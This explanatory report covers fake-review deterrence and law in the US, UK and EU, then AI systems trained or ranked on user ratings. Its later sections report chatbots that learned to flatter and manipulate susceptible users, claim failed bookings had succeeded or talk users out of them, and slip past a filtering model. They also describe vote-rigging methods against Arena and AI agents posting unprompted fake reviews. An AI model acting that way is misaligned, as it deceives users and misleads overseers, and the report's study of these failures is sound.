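Many platforms delete suspected fakes without telling anyone. Silent removal adds no penalty, so it deters sellers only if the reviews disappear before they have paid for themselves. At $19.40 each, the cost worked out earlier for a $25 product, 20 reviews would cost a seller $388. If they earned the seller an extra $80 a week and stayed up for 53 days, Amazon's median delay before deletion, they would bring in $606, a profit of $218. Deletion after four weeks would leave the seller with a loss of $68. Sellers whose campaigns ran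 into Amazon's purge of March 2020 gained little, which fits this reasoning.

*A Tangled Web* (Ananthakrishnan, Li and Smith, 2020) examined the opposite policy, in which a site keeps fraudulent reviews on display and marks them as fraudulent. The study combined randomised experiments with a statistical analysis of large-scale Yelp data. Consumers trusted a site more when it displayed fraudulent reviews alongside genuine ones than when it censored them. The publisher, INFORMS, put the increase at 80% in its announcement, *New Research Says Displaying Fake Reviews Increases Consumer Trust in Review Platforms*. It added that fraudulent reviews affected decisions more when consumers were unsure of a product's quality, and that consumers did not process the content of these reviews effectively. A site that displays fraudulent reviews should therefore probably add a simple label or score rather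 than rely on shoppers to judge the text.

The 80% figure measures trust in the site and does not measure cheating directly, though it is reasonable to infer that labelling fakes deters sellers. Deleting a fake review leaves the seller's page looking clean, while labelling it shows shoppers evidence that the seller paid for praise. The general warning banner that Akesson and colleagues tested could not do this because it did not identify who had cheated. However, a rival could buy obvious fakes for a competitor's page to get it labelled, so a platform needs some evidence of who paid before it blames the seller.

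Lowering a product's ranking suits cases where the evidence is weaker. Products in the Facebook study kept most of their gain in search position for two months after a campaign, so part of the reward came from Amazon's ranking. A platform can withdraw that reward by leaving suspicious reviews out of the ranking calculation. If it wrongly suspects an honest seller, the seller loses the benefit of some reviews but can keep selling. Closing accounts on the same evidence would harm honest sellers much more, and most flagged products can be innocent when few sellers buy reviews.

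Account closure costs a seller no more than replacing the account, so it can be a weaker sanction than it appears. If starting again means $360 in lost income, as in the earlier whitewashing example, the threat of closure deters manipulation that earns $218 only when the chance of detection is above 61%. If the platform also holds $2,000 of the seller's recent revenue and can keep it, a chance of about 9% is enough. A platform with that power can also ruin an honest seller by mistake, so it needs a fair appeal process.

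### Requiring a purchase

Requiring reviewers to buy the product first deters fake reviews before they are posted by making each one more expensive. As on Amazon, attacking a rival then costs much more than praising oneself. A hotel owner who books an empty $150 room in his own hotel gets back all but the booking site's commission, so at a 15% commission the review costs him $22.50. A rival who books the room to leave a one-star review loses the full $150. The requirement is weakest for digital products, which cost almost nothing to supply. On a site that charges a 10% commission, the seller of a $10 download can review it for $1.

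Mayzlin and colleagues found a gap between TripAdvisor and Expedia, which is indirect evidence that requiring reviewers to make a purchase deters some fake reviews. However, paid reviewers on Amazon routinely meet this requirement.

### Suing the brokers

Lawsuits against brokers are meant to cut off the supply of fake reviews. Amazon (2024) reported action against 44 "bad actors" in Europe and Britain, including nine new lawsuits. One, in Austria, targeted three people whose website offered payment or large discounts for fake positive reviews. In China, a broker charged clients to post positive reviews of their products and hostile reviews of their competitors' products. Amazon referred the broker to the local authorities, who confirmed its activities. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon to Seize 75 'Fake Review' Websites After Court Victory*, Amazon won a case in July 2025 against two people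 who ran more than 75 websites selling fake reviews and seller accounts, and the court ordered the transfer of the sites.

Fake review brokers can keep operating after losing in court. EcomCrew's *Amazon's Claimed to Shut Down Fake Review Brokers But They Didn't*, a post on a blog for online sellers, found brokers' websites still working, apparently run by the same people, after Amazon said it had closed them. The blog bought a fake review, which was still on the product's page weeks later. Most of the sites operate from countries such as India and Bangladesh, where American judgments are difficult to enforce. One purchase is weak evidence of how often lawsuits fail.

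Brokers' prices would be a better measure, because those still in business should charge more if lawsuits have made the trade riskier. beBOLD Digital, an agency for Amazon sellers, describes the price list of one operation that Amazon sued: $18 and up for a rating without text, $7 for a product question or answer, and as little as $0.55 for a vote marking a review as helpful. A rise of $7 a review would add $140 to the cost of the 20-review campaign above and remove most of its profit. A single list cannot show whether prices have changed, but researchers could collect lists before and after each wave of lawsuits.

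Brokers abroad still have to find clients and reviewers, often on large social networks that regulators can reach. Osborne therefore proposes that regulators require these networks to block more search terms, check advertisers more carefully and punish the people who run the trade. This would need constant work because deleted Facebook groups quickly reappear.

### The American rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adopted a rule specifically about reviews in August 2024. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on October 21 of that year. It bans:

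- writing, creating or selling a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described;
- buying such a review, or getting one from staff, agents or their immediate relatives, when the business knew or should have known that it was false;
- offering an incentive on condition, stated or implied, that a review be positive or negative;
- reviews by a company's own officers and managers that do not disclose the connection;
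- presenting a review site as independent when the company controls it;
- suppressing criticism through groundless legal threats or intimidation, or hiding negative reviews while implying that the rest are complete;
- buying or selling fake followers, likes and similar signs of influence for commercial purposes.

The FTC dropped a proposed ban on review hijacking, in which a seller moves reviews from one product to a substantially different one.

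A business that buys a false review breaks the rule if it should have known the review was false. To obtain a civil penalty, however, the FTC must show that the business actually knew its conduct was deceptive or unfair and against the rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew. When trade associations objected that a "should have known" test would scare companies away from using reviews at all, the FTC replied that the stricter standard for penalties answers this concern. In guidance on the rule, FTC staff list warning signs such as reviews that arrive too soon after purchase to reflect real use, appear in unusual numbers, or describe the wrong product.

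The maximum penalty is $53,088 for each violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (eCFR, 2025). The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed that figure in July 2026. Courts can impose much less, and they decide how to count violations. If a seller had more than about a one in 240 chance of paying a single maximum penalty, the expected loss would exceed the $218 profit in the earlier example. The penalty is therefore large enough to deter small sellers, provided the FTC can find them and collect.

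Sellers, brokers, advertising agencies, reputation firms and people in the business of writing fake reviews can all be liable, but an ordinary customer who takes money for a five-star review cannot. A site that only hosts reviews is exempt, even if it asks for them and averages the stars, and it has no duty to investigate them. It may still break the FTC Act, the general law against deceptive and unfair practices, if it misleads people about its reviews. The FTC brought such a case against Sitejabber, a review platform, for claiming that ratings came from customers who had experienced the product or service.

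Some manipulation falls outside the rule. The ban on false reviews covers experiences, not opinions, so it does not apply to a reviewer who used a blender and pretends to like it, though a seller who paid for that praise would break a different part of the rule. The rule also does not specifically ban asking only satisfied customers for reviews, although FTC staff warn that doing so could violate the FTC Act. It is less clear whether the rule allows the company in the first section to send more samples only to generous reviewers. A company may expect a positive review, but a court might find that cutting off critics implies that the samples are conditional on praise.

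### Britain and the European Union

British law gives platforms more responsibility. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, bans traders from submitting or commissioning reviews that are fake or conceal an incentive. It defines a fake review as one that is presented as based on a person's genuine experience but isn't. It also bans selling services that help others do this. A business that publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones off its site and remove any that get through. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine offenders up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without going to court first.

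Since May 2022, the European Union's amended Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned traders from submitting or commissioning false reviews to promote products. Traders also may not claim that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. Sites that show reviews must tell consumers whether and how they check them. A site can apparently comply by admitting that it does no checking, so this duty is weaker than the British one. National authorities enforce the directive, and in coordinated cross-border cases the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

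| | US rule | UK Act | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller who buys fakes | Liable if it knew or should have known | Liable | Liable |
| Broker | Liable | Liable | Liable if it submits or commissions fakes |
| Ordinary reviewer | Not liable | Not liable unless acting as a trader | Not liable unless acting as a trader |
| Platform that only hosts reviews | Not liable | Liable if it fails to take reasonable steps | Liable if it vouches for reviews without reasonable checks |

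A platform that profits from inflated scores has little legal reason to act against fake reviews under the American exemption, but the British duty gives it one. However, a platform that fears a fine for missing fakes may delete too many genuine reviews, and honest reviewers rarely have the time or money to object.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC was slow to enforce its rule on consumer reviews. By December 2025, fourteen months after the rule took effect, it had alleged a violation in only one case, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). That case, against Growth Cave, was mainly about false earnings claims, but it also concerned testimonials from people who had not disclosed that they worked for the company. On December 22 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name. Its template letter gave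 the example of a business that paid employees for obtaining five-star reviews from friends and family. A letter carries no fine, but a company that continues such conduct after receiving one will struggle to deny knowing about the rule, which makes it easier to penalise.

The 2026 cases were more serious. In April the FTC accused TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, of breaking both the FTC Act and the reviews rule. According to Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, the FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment on the company and its two principals, but they must pay only $750,000 because, according to the FTC, they cannot afford the rest.

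If a court had counted just 2,000 of those reviews as separate violations, the maximum penalty would have been over $106 million, though some of the reviews may predate the rule. The actual payment, which also covers the health claims, works out to $375 for each of those 2,000 reviews. TruHeight's principals probably lost more than they expected when they started, but a seller who spends the proceeds quickly could conclude from the case that penalties are reduced to whatever money the seller has left.

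In May the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which posed as a local repair business but had no technicians. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes allegations that the owner, staff and relatives posted praise for fake local companies, used photos of real people and bought more reviews. The complaint seeks civil penalties under the Consumer Reviews Rule. Customers often never received the service these reviews helped to sell, so the case would probably have been worth bringing even without the reviews.

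The largest sum came in November, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that the allegations covered delivery times and the origin of cotton as well as reviews. The order prohibits Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein did not admit liability, and because the $100 million settles all the allegations together, it is unclear how much Shein would have paid over reviews alone.

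In Britain, the CMA has so far changed platforms' conduct mainly through undertakings, which are formal promises that end an investigation without a finding of guilt. In January 2025, Google promised to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses caught using fake reviews, block new reviews of those businesses, and delete all reviews of repeat offenders for at least six months. In June, after an investigation that Martin (2025) says lasted four years, Amazon promised stronger measures against fake reviews and review hijacking, including bans on sellers and reviewers.

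Google's promised sanctions go further than silently removing fake reviews. A business that loses all its reviews for six months has to attract customers without them, as a new business does. A restaurant cannot escape this by changing its name as easily as an online seller can, because it would also have to persuade local customers that it was a different restaurant. To find out whether the sanctions work, researchers could track businesses seen buying reviews in Britain and in a country where Google has not made these promises, and compare how many still buy them a year later.

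The CMA's newer powers have not yet produced a result on reviews. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) lists five open investigations, into Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists. The CMA had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April 2026, all in other cases. Cochrane, who directs the CMA's consumer protection work, also warns that a business can break the law by commissioning reviews even if it doesn't pay for them, for example by asking staff to write some.

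### When enforcement silences honest reviewers

Sellers can use the law against their critics. A customer who has written a truthful one-star review gains nothing by keeping it up. If a lawyer's letter creates even a 1% chance of a $20,000 legal bill, the expected cost is $200, so it is sensible for the customer to delete the review. The seller's other customers then don't see the warning.

The FTC's rule bans anyone, not only businesses, from making legal threats that have no basis in existing law or no evidence behind them, and from using physical threats, intimidation or knowingly false public accusations. But the rule gives individuals no right to sue, so a reviewer who receives a groundless threat depends on the FTC to take up the case. A threat with a weak legal basis may also be lawful and frighten the reviewer just as much. An earlier American law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act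 of 2016, prohibits standard contracts that stop customers from posting reviews.

Wrongful removal is harder to challenge in the United States than in the European Union. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews lets a seller withhold a review from its own site if it reasonably believes the review is fake, and doesn't require the seller to offer an appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post, and all but the smallest platforms must offer a way to complain. An appeal helps only people who notice the removal and care enough to contest it, and a paid reviewer may be more likely to do so than a customer with nothing at stake.

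### Reviews that an AI agent writes unprompted

The American rule does not mention AI agents, so how it applies to them has to be inferred. It bans a business from writing or creating a review attributed to a person who does not exist. Unlike the ban on buying reviews, this ban does not depend on what the business knew. If a shop owner tells an agent to increase sales and the agent posts praise under an invented customer's name, a court would probably treat the review as the shop's own, because the agent is the shop's software and not a separate legal person.

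It seems weak for the owner to argue that a business writes only what somebody in it decides to write, since any business could then avoid the rule by giving vague instructions. The owner has a better defence against a civil penalty, which requires knowledge. An owner with no reason to suspect the agent might escape a penalty for the first incident, though a court could still order the conduct to stop. An owner who had ignored a log showing 40 new reviews would have a much weaker defence.

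The rule separately covers false reviews that a business obtains from its "agents", but that term probably does not include software. FTC staff, explaining the term's use elsewhere in the rule, give examples such as representatives of advertising agencies and review management firms.

It is less certain whether the agent's developer could be liable. In 2024 the FTC settled a case against Rytr, whose AI tool wrote reviews containing details the user had not supplied. DLA Piper notes that one user had generated more than 83,000 reviews of moving services, although the complaint did not allege that any review appeared online. In December 2025 the FTC set aside the settlement order because it concluded that the alleged facts broke no law and that the order burdened AI innovation. A future case could turn out differently if an agent also posts the reviews it writes, because Rytr's users made that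 decision themselves.

If a buyer's agent orders shoes and then posts, unprompted, that they are very comfortable, the review describes an experience nobody has had. The American rule would not make the shopper liable, as an ordinary consumer, or the shoe seller, who neither wrote nor bought the review. The developer might be the only possible defendant. Under the British definition, the review looks plainly fake, and the site that published it would need to have taken reasonable steps against such reviews. If the agent instead reported that the parcel came two days late, the review could be accurate, but it is unclear whether a delivery record that only software has examined counts as "a person's genuine experience".

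Cochrane cites CMA guidance on how existing consumer law applies to AI agents, and expects businesses that deploy AI to remain accountable to consumers. This is the regulator's position, but courts may still have to decide where a business's responsibility ends.

The American definition of a consumer review also requires that the evaluation be by a consumer or someone presented as one. If a company's purchasing agent openly rates another company's agent, the rating probably falls outside the rule, even if it is false. The FTC might still be able to act under the general ban on deceptive practices, but without the rule's specific prohibitions and their penalties.

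## AI systems trained or ranked on user ratings

Developers train AI systems on user ratings, which changes how the systems behave. Rankings based on user ratings also affect which systems people choose.

A restaurant owner who notices that flattered diners leave better reviews can still decide not to flatter anyone. In reinforcement learning, an AI model writes several answers to a request, a scoring system rates them, and training software automatically adjusts the model to make answers like the highest-rated ones more likely. If flattering answers earn more approval than frank ones, the model becomes more flattering, even if nobody notices the pattern and the developer only wanted the model to be more helpful.

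### What a chatbot learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that training on user ratings can lead a chatbot to manipulate and deceive users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on those with the highest and lowest ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

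| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error, which they could not see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Advice that led them to try it, because they enjoyed it at first | To leave out the risks |
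| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The tactics first arose only through random variation in the chatbot's answers, and training on user ratings then reinforced them. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one over three times the chatbot's size, changed in the same way.

In these experiments every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy task with only 2% of users susceptible. Each user had a short background that made the susceptible users sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others sound independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still picked out the susceptible users when their backgrounds did not call them gullible.

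Training on user ratings favours a chatbot that encourages susceptible users and gives everyone else sound advice. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice earns 98% approval, one that encourages everyone earns 2%, and one that identifies each group and responds accordingly earns 100%. A developer who watched only average approval would see it rise from 98% to 100% and might take this for an improvement.

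Standard safety tests did not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues tested the trained chatbots on public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The chatbots' scores often barely differed from the original model's, and matched them when only 2% of users were susceptible.

### Remedies that failed, and what simulations leave open

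The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task, even when such examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the remedy worked.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some tasks, although none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York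 in such weather. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the user will eventually discover.

The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users susceptible. The experiment therefore shows how training on favourable ratings for harmful behaviour affects a chatbot, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, or how soon they would regret it. The researchers concede that the advice task, in which users enjoyed the harmful choice, was unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes the exact number of such people less important, because a chatbot with millions of users will have some who give these ratings.

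Experiments with real people support part of the finding. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading evaluators about factual questions and code. Those evaluators were less exposed to manipulation than ordinary users would be, because a model usually has no information about the evaluator who will score it and cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations with a customer has much more information about that person.

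### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, a product that about 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the increase in sycophancy partly to user ratings. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

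A modest change in the weight given to user approval can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 80% for the main signal and 20% for user approval, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66, but at 60% and 40% the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the frank answer scores higher on the main signal and that signal still has the larger weight.

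The episode does not isolate the effect of thumbs-up data, because the same update changed how the model used memory and more recent information. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. The simulated chatbot singled out susceptible users, but OpenAI does not describe its own model as doing so. It had, however, seen cases in which the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse.

OpenAI explained that it released the update because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. The user trial counted thumbs-up ratings among other measures, so it partly tested the model on what it had been trained to achieve. A model trained on ratings should also be checked against evidence that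 was not used in its training.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to invite some users to try models early, and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials go well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

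Long-term satisfaction is a better target when users eventually discover their mistake. A customer who follows bad investment advice may find out within a year, but one who receives a confident but wrong account of medieval history may stay satisfied because they never learn it was wrong.

### How votes become a ranking

The best-known ranking of AI models by public vote is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names.

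Arena turns the votes into scores with a method called the Bradley–Terry model, which takes account of the strength of each opponent. On the scale it uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead only 51.4%. Models with nearly equal scores can therefore change places after a fairly small number of votes.

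The ranking is now commercially important. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, and the company says tens of millions of people visit each month. Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI developers, so it earns money from the kind of companies it ranks, much as a marketplace takes commission from its sellers.

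### Rigging the votes

Arena hides the models' names so that visitors cannot vote for a favourite. Two studies from January 2025 tested how well this protects the ranking. They used offline copies of about 1.7 million real votes to avoid disturbing the live site.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that software could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy, which would let an attacker vote for that model whenever it appeared. In the simulations, moving a model by one place among the top five took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Each model appeared in only a small share of comparisons, so the attacker had to start between 10,000 and 196,000 comparisons to cast those votes.

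Models with few votes were easier to move in the rankings, just as sellers with few ratings are. It took 381 false votes to raise the lowest-ranked model in the study four places, but 3,127 to raise the fifth-ranked model to first.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found an approach that needs fewer comparisons. Arena estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can affect the score of a third. For example, if a model has often beaten a certain opponent, false victories for that opponent make the model's own record look stronger. An attacker can therefore use almost every comparison, and in the simulations a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Min and colleagues counted every comparison, so their figure corresponds to the other study's 10,000 or more comparisons, not its 163 votes.

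In one of their simulations, a small model rose one place after about 27,000 ordinary votes, but 15 places with rigged votes. Neither study shows that anyone has rigged the real ranking, and Arena told the first team that it knew of no attempts.

### What the defences cost an attacker

The first team worked with Arena on defences and wrote down what an attack would cost:

C = (N / m)a + Nb + d

Here N is the number of comparisons the attacker starts, m is the number the site allows per account, a is the price of an account, b is the cost of each comparison, and d is the cost of building software to recognise the model. Without defences, one account is enough and each comparison is nearly free, so the total cost is about d, which the team estimated at $440.

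Lowering the top model by one place took 35,000 comparisons in the simulations. Suppose the site allows 50 per account, an account costs $1, and passing a test meant to stop bots costs 2 cents. The attack then costs $1,840, which is still trivial for a company with a model to promote. Rejecting requests that someone has used before is a stronger defence, because the attacker has to prepare for each new request. The team estimated that this would add about $2.20 per comparison, or $77,000 in this example.

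However, a developer promoting its own model could avoid much of that expense, because it can keep a record of everything the model writes and recognise its answers without special software. The defence is therefore weakest against developers, who gain most from a high rank.

When the study came out, Arena already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and more bot tests. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena also began removing votes from people whose voting patterns were statistically abnormal. The first team had tested this type of filter. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. Publishing slightly altered scores exposed the second group too, but made the ranking less accurate for everyone.

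The team considered it almost impossible to stop an attacker who could afford to hire many real people with separate accounts and ordinary habits, like the Amazon customers whom sellers recruit on Facebook.

### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer can also raise its score without any false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and publish a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories in the three months they observed.

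Choosing the highest score among several versions of a model inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 6 points too high on average with two equally good versions, about 15 with ten, and about 20 with 27.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the live Arena site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the scores did not really differ because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a company can still take advantage of such random differences by publishing only the higher score.

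Arena's better argument was that new votes correct the error. If a score is 20 points too high after 3,000 votes, 3,000 more unbiased votes reduce the error to about 10 points, and 27,000 more reduce it to 2. Arena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes arrived. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, but their paper reports about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the researchers assume the versions differ. The gain from luck alone therefore seems modest and temporary for a model that keeps receiving votes.

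New votes do not remove an advantage that comes from voters' real preferences. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model, the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena argues that any lasting gain of this kind must come from a better model and that helping developers find their best version is good, but this argument holds only if voters prefer the better model.

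The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on LMArena ranked second. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site. Even if all the votes were honest, the ranking was based on a different model from the one released to the public.

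Developers can also train their models on data from the sites that rank them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received less than a third between them. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the test used 500 fixed requests and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore does not show how many places a developer would gain on the site, but the narrow improvement suggests that the model mainly learned to do well in Arena's kind of contest.

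Both sides had something at stake. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and Arena was defending its product.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit the number of versions a company could test, perhaps to three at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets companies test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. A later text, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows both. However, once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop the test, and it publishes the result.

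Arena did make other changes. Since September 2025 it has dealt with the lucky scores by marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. To address cases like Llama 4, it requires a company that offers a model on Arena shortly before its general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and it removes the model from the ranking if they turn out to differ.

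LMArena keeps a public list of models it has retired. In mid-2025, its *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking. The company's 2026 texts promise only a fraction of the data it collects, which may make it harder for outsiders to check the ranking for rigged votes.

These changes do not address Willison's objection that the public cannot see how often a company produces a poor model if it tests dozens of versions and publishes one good score. A buyer would judge a developer whose only attempt scored 1,300 quite differently from one that reached 1,300 once in 27 attempts.

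### Why identity checks are not enough

An AI system can get an undeserved rating in three ways, and checking who the voters are helps against only one of them.

| Act | Who gives the rating | Is the rating sincere? | Effect of an identity check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Producing false ratings | Invented users, or people who vote as instructed | No | Removes invented users but not hired ones |
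| Soliciting favourable ratings | Real users who already seem satisfied | Yes | None |
| Pleasing a rater who cannot judge the work | Real users who believe the work is good | Yes | None |

A chatbot could solicit favourable ratings by asking for a thumbs-up only after the user had thanked it, much as some human sellers send reminders only to happy customers. If asking at such moments raised the average rating, training on that average could teach the chatbot to do it without anyone programming it to. The developer can prevent this fairly easily by choosing at random which conversations to ask about and ignoring ratings that the chatbot requested itself. Publishing only the best of 27 private scores has a similar effect to selective asking, except that the developer selects among honest votes after people have cast them.

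It is much harder to prevent a system from pleasing raters who cannot judge its answers. In the booking task, the user could not see that the tool had failed, and so approved of a false answer. A passport check would not have caught this, because the approval was sincere and came from a real person with one account and no connection to the developer.

Asking users for ratings later can reduce the advantage of falsely claiming success. Suppose an agent attempts 100 bookings and 20 fail. A truthful agent gets 85 approvals, 80 for the successes and five from users who appreciate its honesty about a failure. An agent that always claims success gets 100 approvals that day. If the developer asks again after the travel date, the truthful agent still has 85 approvals and the other has at most 80. But fewer people reply to a late request, training takes longer, and users may never discover some mistakes,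 such as an error in a tax return that nobody audits.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference rankings based on public voting measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model performs in long, consequential tasks. This criticism goes too far for requests where the user's taste is what matters, such as a birthday poem. It is more serious when a voter compares two legal arguments or two long computer programs and can check neither.

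Arena has begun to use measures other than votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents based partly on what happens while they work, including whether users download an agent's files, object to its actions or ask it to try again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top of the first list, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. A rank does not show how often a model makes false claims or whether training on user ratings caused them.

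These measures can also reward the wrong behaviour. Until 30 September 2026, Arena's score for responding to correction counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model got no credit for being right the first time. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine could score 90%, while one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it scored zero. Arena now judges every turn it can, so avoiding mistakes also counts.

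Two weeks later it corrected a similar fault in its score for handling failed computer commands, and had a language model decide which commands had failed. The model checks each command's purpose and outcome, which many users never examine, but it can still make mistakes. In the booking experiment, the model that filtered the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings but let through its attempts to talk users out of booking.

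## Reputation scores in markets of AI agents

A company choosing an AI model can consult a ranking such as Arena's, but an AI agent buying data or computing from another company's agent may have no information about the seller. ERC-8004 is a public standard intended to give such agents a shared reputation system. It specifies how to register agents and record feedback about them on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and no single company controls. It went live on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, on 29 January 2026.

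### What the registry records

An owner who registers an agent receives a numbered token that serves as the agent's identity. The token can link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. Anyone except the agent's owner or an authorised operator can post feedback, which consists of a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to evidence such as a proof of payment. Reviewers can withdraw feedback but cannot erase it. Owners can transfer the token, and because the ratings are tied to its number, a buyer also gets its record.

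Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every agent registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
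| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

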